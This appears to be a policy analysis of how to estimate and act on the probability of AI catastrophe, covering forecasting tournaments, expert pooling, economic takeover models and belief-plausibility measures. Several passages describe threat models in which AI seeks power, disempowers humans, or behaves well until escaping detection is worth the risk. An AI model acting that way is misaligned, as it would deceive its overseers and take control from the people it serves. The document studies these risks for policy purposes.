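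Expecting fast change didn't help the experts on every question. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' median forecast of $3.50 was further off than the superforecasters' $4.50. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

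Other forecasts of AI came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most median forecasts for a set of AI tests in 2025 were right or fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the forecast was 40 percent and models scored 40.7 percent. The exception was a cybersecurity test, on which models scored 82 percent against a forecast of 62 percent.

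In the tournament, the more accurate forecasters did not share a view of catastrophe that policymakers could adopt. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the scored questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so this doesn't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about AI. As a group, the experts were both more worried and more accurate about AI, but four related surprises are weak evidence for a connection.

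### Why short-range skill says little about extinction

Much of the disagreement would remain even if the superforecasters accepted the other group's view of how fast AI will improve. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still differed widely when both assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. Benchmark scores can't resolve this remaining disagreement, which is about what very capable AI will do, because they only track how fast AI improves.

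Superforecasters earned their reputation on shorter-term questions. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days, so forecasters could learn how they had done and adjust. Nobody has received such feedback on forecasts of human extinction, or on estimates that depend on some other event happening first.

A rule that always predicts no change did well in the tournament, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who follows this rule will score well year after year but give no warning of the first event that breaks the pattern.

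The absence of a catastrophe won't resolve the disagreement either. Suppose one forecaster spreads a 20 percent chance of catastrophe evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, and another spreads a 0.12 percent chance the same way. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, that favours the second forecaster by only about 1.02 to 1. If none has happened by 2100, the ratio rises to 1.25 to 1. Even that would be weaker evidence than a single surprising result on a mathematics test, for which the ratio between the two groups was more than 2 to 1.

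### Slow to settle, or too slow

Evidence may eventually resolve the disagreement, but slowly. The collaboration's final medians were 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics, which correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830. If both sides agree on how much each new result counts, Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same factor. Results that together favour safety by a little over 25 to 1 would bring the concerned group below 1 percent, while results that favour danger by 830 to 1 would bring the sceptics to 50 percent. Decades of tests, incidents and scored forecasts could plausibly add up to either total. Most of the collaboration's questions and more of the tournament's resolve in 2030. One of the tournament's is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1 percent and experts 9 percent.

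But the calculation assumes that both sides interpret each result the same way, and often they don't. They disagree about whether explosive growth would be good or bad news, and about whose change of mind would count as evidence. Better tests would help with the question about evaluators, where nearly everyone agreed that finding dangerous abilities would be a bad sign, but they would do little to persuade someone who doubts that such abilities lead to extinction.

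The time available to settle the dispute also depends on which side is right. If AI displaces humans as the main force in the world around 2045, people have less than two decades, and the demonstrations that would persuade sceptics may come late in that period. If it happens in 2450, they have centuries. A government that waits for agreement is therefore relying on the sceptics' timetable, which is itself in dispute.

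The disagreement will probably not be resolved in time for decisions due before 2030. The best question the participants could find was expected to close about a twentieth of the gap, and even if real events close several times as much, a large gap will remain. Resolution is more likely in time for later decisions, provided that evaluators improve their methods and both sides say in advance what each result would mean.

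Some decisions may not require agreement on the probability. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Those figures are close to the groups' median forecasts for AI killing more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100, which were 1 percent for the sceptics and 32 percent for the concerned group.

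## Which kind of uncertainty the AI estimates express

The sceptic thought that a 1 percent risk and a 25 percent risk call for the same response, and that may be true for some policies. For others, both the figure and the evidence behind it matter. An overall probability of AI catastrophe combines the answers to several questions, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

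### What people can count

To treat AI catastrophe as variability, an analyst would need a population of civilisations that had built very capable AI, with a record of how many survived. We know of only one civilisation, our own, and it has not yet built such AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examine the substitutes people have tried for such a record, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They conclude that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

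Analysts can estimate the frequency of some unprecedented events. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear tests and some physics then show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this estimate because asteroid impacts are a purely physical process.

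In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI. There are too few to show a trend. An extrapolation would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

Some parts of the problem have measurable frequencies. A company can count how many of a million conversations included a request for help with a weapon, and how often its model complied. It can also count failures across all the businesses that use the model. If a million independent uses produce no serious failure, the rate of serious failures is probably below 3 in a million.

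However, uses of the same model aren't independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that safety failures may be correlated across systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many purposes. A flaw that only rare circumstances trigger could appear in every copy at once. As evidence about such a flaw, a million uses in ordinary conditions are closer to one observation than to a million independent ones.

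A clean record could also mislead if an AI system has long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that such a system might behave well long after its release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. Its failure rate would stay at zero until circumstances changed. Failure counts therefore measure present harms well but are a poor guide to the chance of losing control of a more capable system later.

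### An estimate built from six steps

A forecaster who has no population to count can break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this for scenarios in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power.

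The table gives his probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns are for two invented readers, one whose probabilities for the first five steps are each ten percentage points lower than his, and one whose are each ten points higher.

| Step, by 2070 | Original estimate | Less worried reader | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 55% | 75% |
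| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
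| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. The two readers differ by at most 20 percentage points on any step and might find little to argue about in each one, yet their final answers differ almost sevenfold. If each reader moved another ten points away from the original estimate on every step, their final answers would be 0.5 and 25 percent, a fiftyfold difference.

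Differences multiply like this only when one person is more worried at every step. A reader who is more worried at some steps and less at others will end up closer to the original figure. But a person's answers are probably correlated, since someone who trusts engineers to build safe systems may also trust governments to contain the unsafe ones. When Carlsmith put low or high values into all the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Drawing values at random narrowed the range a little, but he notes that this missed some of the correlations. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 it was above 10 percent.

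For anyone who accepts the six steps, all this is parameter uncertainty, and research can reduce some of it. Evidence about the pace of AI progress bears mostly on the first step. If that step were certain, the product would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, and if the second were certain as well, to 9.9 percent. So rapid progress can't make this estimate very high unless it also changes the probabilities of the later steps. It might change them, because an earlier arrival would leave less time to work on controlling what AI systems aim for. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time for that work.

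A forecaster's estimate also depends on how they divide the problem into steps. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 percent, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They may also underestimate the probability of later steps because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones have happened. But a forecaster who uses few steps may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

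As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The agreement with his six-step estimate is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

### Disagreement about the steps themselves

The six steps are a model, and they leave out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith excluded failures that don't involve power-seeking and cases in which people misuse AI to gain power. Even for power-seeking AI, he regarded the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound, because a system might seize power without every step being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that. His 5 percent is therefore not comparable with a survey answer about the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe.

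Experts also disagree about whether AIs will be the kind of system the steps describe. In Field's survey, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. The six-step estimate partly allows for the first view. Its 20 percent chance that there won't be strong incentives to build the systems its steps describe comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful.

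Someone convinced that AI will remain a tool might put the second step at 5 percent instead of 80, which cuts the product to 0.3 percent. But that may not be their estimate of AI catastrophe. They may worry about dictators with powerful tools, a risk they would estimate using different steps.

Kolt and colleagues describe another possibility, treating AI as part of a complex system in which damage can spread between connected networks. For example, a blackout can cause an internet outage that then causes more blackouts. Such a disaster would not require any AI to seek power, and an analyst would look for it in the connections between systems rather than in any one system's goals.

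Bayesian model averaging could in principle combine these accounts, but someone would have to supply the weights. The problem resembles that of dioxin, where two curves fitted the data on exposed workers but diverged at low doses. People who expect AI systems to be tools and people who expect them to be agents can look at the same systems today and make very different predictions about much more capable ones.

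### The tests for deep uncertainty

Under Lempert's definition, uncertainty is deep when the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes cannot be settled.

The disagreement between Field's two outlooks meets the part about models in the definition of deep uncertainty, and the spread of estimates meets the part about probabilities. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended up putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.12 and 20 percent. Estimates also differ widely among people with similar training. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the middle half of the AI specialists in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction between 0.25 and 12 percent, nearly a fiftyfold range. They also read the forecasters' written reasons, including a scenario in which an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They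 found no quantitative models behind these reasons, especially for what would happen once powerful AI exists.

The part about values is only partly true here. Hardly anyone in this debate wants humanity to die out, but people disagree about how much to give up to make extinction slightly less likely. Some count the loss of all the future people who would never live, and so consider almost any reduction in risk worth the sacrifice. The last of the six steps also involves a value judgment, because someone who expected AI systems to create a good future might not call the disempowerment of humans a catastrophe, although Carlsmith thinks it very probably would be.

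The Institute of Medicine committee also cites a 2012 paper by Cox that adds a fourth difficulty, doubt about which regulatory options exist. This applies to AI because nobody knows whether governments could enforce a worldwide halt to its development.

The remaining test is to wait and see which camp is right, and the camps will probably still disagree widely in 2030. Kolt and colleagues see the same difficulty in regulation generally, because by the time people properly understand AI systems' capabilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

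So for a government that has to decide before 2030 and answer to both camps, the uncertainty about the overall probability is deep. The label fits some parts of the problem better than others:

| Question | Available evidence | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people misuse today's models? | Counts | Variability |
| When will AI outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power? | Trends, and forecasts that people can score | Mostly parameter uncertainty |
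| Will advanced AI pursue goals of its own? | Theory, and tests of less capable systems | Model uncertainty, deep if the decision comes before better tests |
| Could people regain control after a very serious failure? | No comparable cases | Deep for any decision due before such a failure |

An overall estimate multiplies the answers to questions like these, so it is no better supported than the weakest answer. Good data on misuse or on the pace of progress can improve the estimate, but they can't make up for having no cases of the last kind.

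### One number from two camps

Suppose an official ignores all this and asks for a single figure from two camps, one at 0.1 percent and the other at 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 20%)/2 = 10.05%.

Probabilities of 0.1 percent and 20 percent correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. The geometric mean of these odds is √(0.001001 × 0.25) = 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 10 percent, and the difference between the two results comes from the choice of averaging method rather than from any fact about AI.

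The two rules also respond to different people:

| Sceptical camp | Concerned camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 10% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 2.5% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the concerned camp, while the geometric mean responds to both.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean when one expert or model is roughly right, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which one is right. If there is a 50 percent chance that the right estimate is 20 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent, the overall probability is about 10 percent.

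The essay also gives an example in which the geometric rule produces probabilities that should add up to 100 percent but don't. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Applied to one event at a time, the geometric rule gives each a probability of 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent.

But the arithmetic mean isn't always the better choice. One commenter on the essay simulated experts who see the same developing evidence at different times, and the average of log odds, which is the geometric rule, did better than the arithmetic mean. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling, of which the arithmetic mean is the simplest case, can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not on epistemic grounds, as the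 right way to combine what they know. They think geometric pooling and a multiplicative rule can both be justified on epistemic grounds, and that the choice between them depends on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information.

Private information can even justify an estimate outside the range of people's individual estimates. If two people both start at 50 percent and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 percent, someone who has both pieces of evidence should estimate 10 percent.

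The right rule therefore depends on why the camps disagree. If one camp has the correct model of AI and the other is wrong, the answer is near 10 percent. If both are weighing the same evidence imperfectly, 1.6 percent is more defensible. The camps don't agree on which is the case, so choosing a rule brings back the dispute the official hoped to avoid.

### Why a spread of opinions isn't a distribution

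A chart of experts' answers shows only how many people gave each answer. If 5 percent of experts give the highest estimates, that doesn't mean there is a 5 percent chance that the true risk is that high. If a survey reaches nine sceptics for every concerned expert instead of equal numbers, the arithmetic mean of the two camps' estimates falls from 10 to 2.1 percent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Experts who have read the same papers can also share a mistake, in which case the truth may lie outside the range of their answers.

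Anyone who reads the chart as a distribution also implicitly chooses to pool the answers by taking their arithmetic mean. If each answer were a possible value of the true risk, with a probability equal to its share of the answers, the overall chance of catastrophe would have to equal that mean.

It is sometimes better to keep experts' answers separate than to combine them. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, found considerable differences between its experts and suggests that these may reflect different schools of thought. It recommends looking at how each set of judgments affects the decision, since combining them may hide those effects. For AI, this would show an official what to do if the sceptics are right, what to do if the concerned camp is right, and whether the two differ.

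### Whether the numbers may inform policy

Some people defend using the estimates by arguing that nobody can avoid betting on the future. A government that lets AI development continue is acting as if the risk were low enough, whether or not it names a figure. Carlsmith writes that actions often express bets even when nobody has made an explicit forecast, and that a rough number communicates better than a phrase such as "significant risk". His six steps make his estimate easier to dispute, because a critic can point to the step that looks wrong.

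As the betting argument showed, though, a decision reveals only which side of a threshold someone's estimate is on. Suppose a law costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 100. The law is worth passing if that chance is above 2 percent. The two camps' estimates are on opposite sides of that threshold, and so are the two pooled estimates. The government must either pass the law or not, but this doesn't help it determine which estimate to trust.

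Kapoor and Narayanan argue that policymakers should not rely on these estimates at all. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases or to a reliable theory, and neither exists for AI catastrophe. The estimates therefore rest on subjective judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that an unexplained percentage does not meet this standard.

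They also argue that a good track record couldn't validate the estimates. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never answers below 1 percent. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from their logarithmic scores that the other is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

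That conclusion is too strong. The calculation compares average scores over both common and rare events, most of which carry no information about the difference. Someone could instead look only at the events to which a forecaster gave a 1 percent probability. If 300 of these events are unrelated and none happens, the forecaster's probabilities were probably too high, because the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 percent if they were right. Skill at forecasting rare events can therefore be tested, but it is hard to find 300 that resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to carry over, and on this point the argument is hard to answer.

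A commenter under their essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, but an overall probability already includes whatever response the forecaster expects. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation is lower if people would deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, someone may put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 percent because they expect strict regulation. A government that took this figure as a reason not to regulate would remove the cause of the low estimate. Forecasters could avoid this problem by giving separate probabilities with and without the policy, but few of the well-known estimates are given this way.

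A middle position keeps the numbers but uses them only as ranges, or only for parts of the problem. A range can be enough to make a decision. If the law in the example cost 0.04 units instead of 1, it would be worth passing at any probability above 0.08 percent, and both camps would support it. Even Kapoor and Narayanan see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and proposes that analysts rate the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it.

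Critics can reply that a range is just as arbitrary as a single figure, because somebody decides whose estimates to include. Adding one respected forecaster who puts the probability at 1 in a million would end the agreement on the cheap law. Even the 1 to 40 percent range around the six-step estimate leaves out most of the sceptics. The parts of the problem that divide the camps most are also not the ones with the best forecasts.

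I don't expect any of these positions to persuade its opponents, but using ranges requires the least evidence. It gives an answer when all the serious estimates favour the same policy, and otherwise shows which disagreement prevents one. Its main weakness is that it may give no answer on the most expensive decisions, where a government needs help most.

### Whether calling the uncertainty deep takes sides

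People can appeal to deep uncertainty to argue for either more or less regulation. Kolt and colleagues use it to argue that policymakers should be able to act early and on a large scale. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good before the disease has spread, when people know least about it. On this view, the case for strong measures may weaken as knowledge improves, because by then the measures no longer work.

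Kapoor and Narayanan start from the same lack of knowledge and reject restrictions on AI development. They want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Another commenter asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or even likely to increase the risk, if the forecasts are so unreliable. The commenter also asked whether a policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

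Their essay partly answers this in a footnote that places the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom, so estimates that support restrictions need more scrutiny than low ones. This is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from anything about probability, and democracies don't always apply it, as the margins of safety in American environmental law show.

The tools for deep uncertainty can also favour one side, since robust strategies tend to be cautious. The Institute of Medicine committee suggests giving extra weight to bad outcomes when they are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so a regulator who classes AI risk as deeply uncertain and then uses these methods will often end up favouring restrictions.

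Whether that happens depends on which futures the regulator considers. Suppose that without restrictions the loss is 0 if AI is safe and 100 if it is dangerous, and that with restrictions the losses are 10 and 40 respectively. A regulator that minimises its worst loss chooses restrictions. Suppose it also considers a future in which restrictions backfire, perhaps because the work moves to less careful developers, and the loss is 120 with them and 60 without. The worst loss is now 120 with restrictions, from the backfire, and 100 without them, from dangerous AI, so the same cautious rule favours no restrictions.

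Refusing to call the uncertainty deep can also influence policy. An analyst who insists on one number has to choose between something like 10 percent and 1.6 percent, and that choice alone can decide whether an expensive policy looks worthwhile. While people argue, AI development either continues or stops. The kind of uncertainty doesn't determine which of those should be the default, so a government has to defend its choice on other grounds.

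## Applied analyses of AI risk with and without a single probability

Analysts have tried several ways to turn the dispute about AI catastrophe into advice. Some put a single probability into an economic model. Others calculate how high the probability must be for a measure to be worth its cost, ask experts for something other than a probability, or plan for many futures without saying how likely each is. So far, economic modelling has produced the most detailed numerical results about AI. Most of the other work consists of proposals, exercises and examples with invented numbers.

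### The risk a planner would accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner, choosing for everyone, would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. They assume that growth can take off only if AI takes over society's main decisions, because people would make them too slowly. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. After a takeover, it might grow by 30 percent a year, or the AI might have the wrong goals and everyone might die at once.

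The planner values consumption *C* with a standard formula:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

*C* is consumption, measured as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. Welfare is zero both at that minimum and for the dead. θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of *C*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people get.

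The planner adds up welfare over all future years, counting each year about 3 percent less than the one before. Call the total *W*₀ without a takeover and *W*ₐ with a takeover that goes well. A takeover that kills everyone with probability *p* is worth (1 − *p*) × *W*ₐ, so the planner accepts it only if *p* is below

1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

When θ is 1, the two totals are about 378 and 692, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent. When θ is 1.5, the totals are 66.429 and 66.615, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28 percent. The table's middle column shows the published results, and the last column shows the same calculation with a different survival minimum.

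| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | The same, if people now consume 100 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, because most studies of individuals find values above 1. They add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks. At a θ of 1.5, growth and discounting hardly affect the acceptable risk, which never rises above about 0.3 percent, whether the AI economy grows by 5 or 40 percent a year and whether the discount rate is 0.2 or 5 percent.

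The survival minimum matters much more. The published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year, which is far too low. At a θ of 1.5, the figures also imply that people already have more than 99 percent of the welfare they could ever have, so even enormous growth adds almost nothing. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk is 22 times higher. This changes the 0.28 percent figure but not the finding that risk aversion matters enormously.

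Suppose two advisers put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 0.12 percent and 20 percent. These figures are the two camps' final medians in the adversarial collaboration, though for a different event. On the published results, both advisers should accept the takeover if θ is 1 and refuse it if θ is 2, but they should give different advice if θ is 1.5. So a disagreement about how much risk is worth taking can matter more than a disagreement about how large the risk is. The first is a disagreement about values, which is the third part of Lempert's definition of deep uncertainty.

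Because of discounting, a planner with a θ of 1.5 would accept a takeover certain to kill everyone if it happened at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 counts for only about 0.28 percent of the total, so losing it is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. People who think lives in the distant future matter as much as lives today would reject the discount rate. Without discounting, the planner would not accept certain extinction at any date.

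The model also shows why an overall p(doom) is the wrong number for this decision. Growiec and Prettner build it from four probabilities:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, and *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. *p*₄ is the chance that, if its goals start out right, it can't correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. If they are 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent, it is 15 percent. The totals are close, but once AI has taken over, the chance of doom is 75 percent in the first case and 19 percent in the second. With θ at 1 and later failures arriving after 50 years, the planner would refuse a takeover in the first case and accept it in the second.

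If nobody can stop AI development, the planner can still pay to make it safer. With θ at 1, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover. Growiec and Prettner say that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate, the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption. Here they set *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 1 percent each, which gives about 25 percent at their central growth and discount rates.

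But those 1 percent chances apply only after a takeover, which has a probability of just 0.5 percent in the illustration they match to LeCun. Once that is included, the planner would pay about 0.14 percent of consumption, which is still on the order of $100 billion a year worldwide. They cite a figure of about $50 million for world spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but their conclusion that the world spends too little probably still holds after this correction. That conclusion depends on the spending being effective, because the calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely.

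### Thresholds

Real measures, like the law in the earlier example that would halve the chance of a disaster, remove only part of a risk. In general, if a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the chance of a loss *L*, its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking once *p* passes a threshold:

*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, about ten years of world output, and four advisers put its probability at 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent.

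| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Advisers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety testing | $5 billion | 1% | 0.05% | All four |
| Slower AI development | $2 trillion | 10% | 2% | The two at 5% and 20% |

Even the least worried adviser expects the testing to save 0.001 × 0.01 × $1,000 trillion = $10 billion, twice what it costs.

The slowdown is different because the threshold falls inside the range of their estimates. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, the slowdown wastes $1.9 trillion. If it is 20 percent, rejecting the slowdown forgoes an expected net gain of $18 trillion. An official who takes only those two estimates seriously should favour the slowdown if the higher one has at least a 10 percent chance of being right. Deciding whether it does still requires judging the experts, but that is easier than judging the future of AI.

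The other quantities in the formula can be just as uncertain. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts in a Delphi study because nobody knows how well the proposed legal and policy measures would work. The threshold falls to 1 percent if the slowdown removes 20 percent of the risk, and rises to 20 percent if it removes only 1 percent. If the slowdown increases the risk, no probability justifies it. So the advisers could agree on *p* and still disagree about the slowdown. The same applies to the testing, which the least worried adviser would no longer support if it removed less than 0.5 percent of the risk.

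The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. Counting all the people who would never be born might make *L* a thousand times larger, which would lower the threshold for the slowdown to 0.002 percent. All four advisers would then support it. Threshold analysis therefore works best for cheap measures whose effects are fairly well known.

### Belief and plausibility

An expert's single probability doesn't show how much evidence the expert has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to explain CSET's proposal to rate the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. In the example, you have seen three sides of the die, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

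One side certainly has a star, so your **belief** in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so the **plausibility** of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the other three sides that could have a star, and it would disappear if you looked at them.

The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among single outcomes. This theory also lets the analyst put weight on a set of outcomes without dividing it further. For the die, the weights are 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank". For any event *A*,

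belief in *A* = the total weight on sets that contain only outcomes in *A*

plausibility of *A* = the total weight on sets that contain at least one outcome in *A* = 1 − belief in "not *A*".

Neither number depends on a guess about the unseen sides, but a single probability does. Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Giving each unseen side an even chance of having a star yields 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 5/12. Lohn's brief treats these as the same assumption, but they lead to different probabilities.

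For AI, policymakers would keep asking experts for a probability and add two questions. How strong is the evidence that this catastrophe will happen? How strong is the evidence that it won't? If the answers are *C* and *N*, the expert's ignorance is 1 − *C* − *N*. Belief in the catastrophe is *C*, and its plausibility is 1 − *N*. Lohn converts the answers to a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*). These three sets of answers are among the brief's examples:

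| Expert | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| C | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

A and B report the same probability, although A claims to know everything relevant and B almost nothing. B's and C's probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as the two camps' did at the start of the adversarial collaboration. But B and C agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. If the camps disagreed in the same way, research should concentrate on the reasons for thinking AI will be safe.

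Nobody knows whether they are. Lohn knew of no work that had used these measures for AI risk. The two camps' reasons suggest that they disagree about both kinds of evidence.

The conversion formula is flawed because the people with the least evidence can get the least stable probabilities. B's 25 percent comes entirely from the ratio between two tiny numbers. An expert with no evidence either way would have to divide zero by zero, though an undefined result may be right for someone who knows nothing.

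Combining experts' judgments raises further problems. If one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain, the combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85 and 80 percent, and on which of two rules the analyst uses to combine them.

| Meaning of the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
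| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

When the rest of each expert's weight counts as evidence against catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the experts' weights. This gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 4.2 percent. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 3 percent and plausibility rises to 32 percent.

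Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a version of geometric pooling. When the experts are 30 percent reliable, this method gives a belief of 5.2 percent and a plausibility of about 75 percent.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 percent, while another is 99 percent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 percent. Combining their opinions with the rule gives a tumour 100 percent, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out. Lohn acknowledges that rules for combining evidence can give strange and varied answers and calls this an important shortcoming. Citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl,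 Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability after analysts combine conflicting evidence.

An analyst can also check a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes, but a belief of 0.05 percent with a plausibility of 99.85 percent is compatible with almost any set of outcomes. Lohn admits that using these new numbers is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. The brief's defence is that the aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not just to measure it.

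That defence works better for the two questions than for the arithmetic. The questions take almost no effort to ask and would distinguish A from B. But the answers don't settle what an official should do, because the slowdown's 2 percent threshold lies well inside the gap between B's belief and plausibility. The official would still need one of the rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. Lohn expects that very high plausibilities may encourage more aggressive policies. Such figures should be treated with caution, since any hazard that nobody has studied will have a plausibility near 100 percent.
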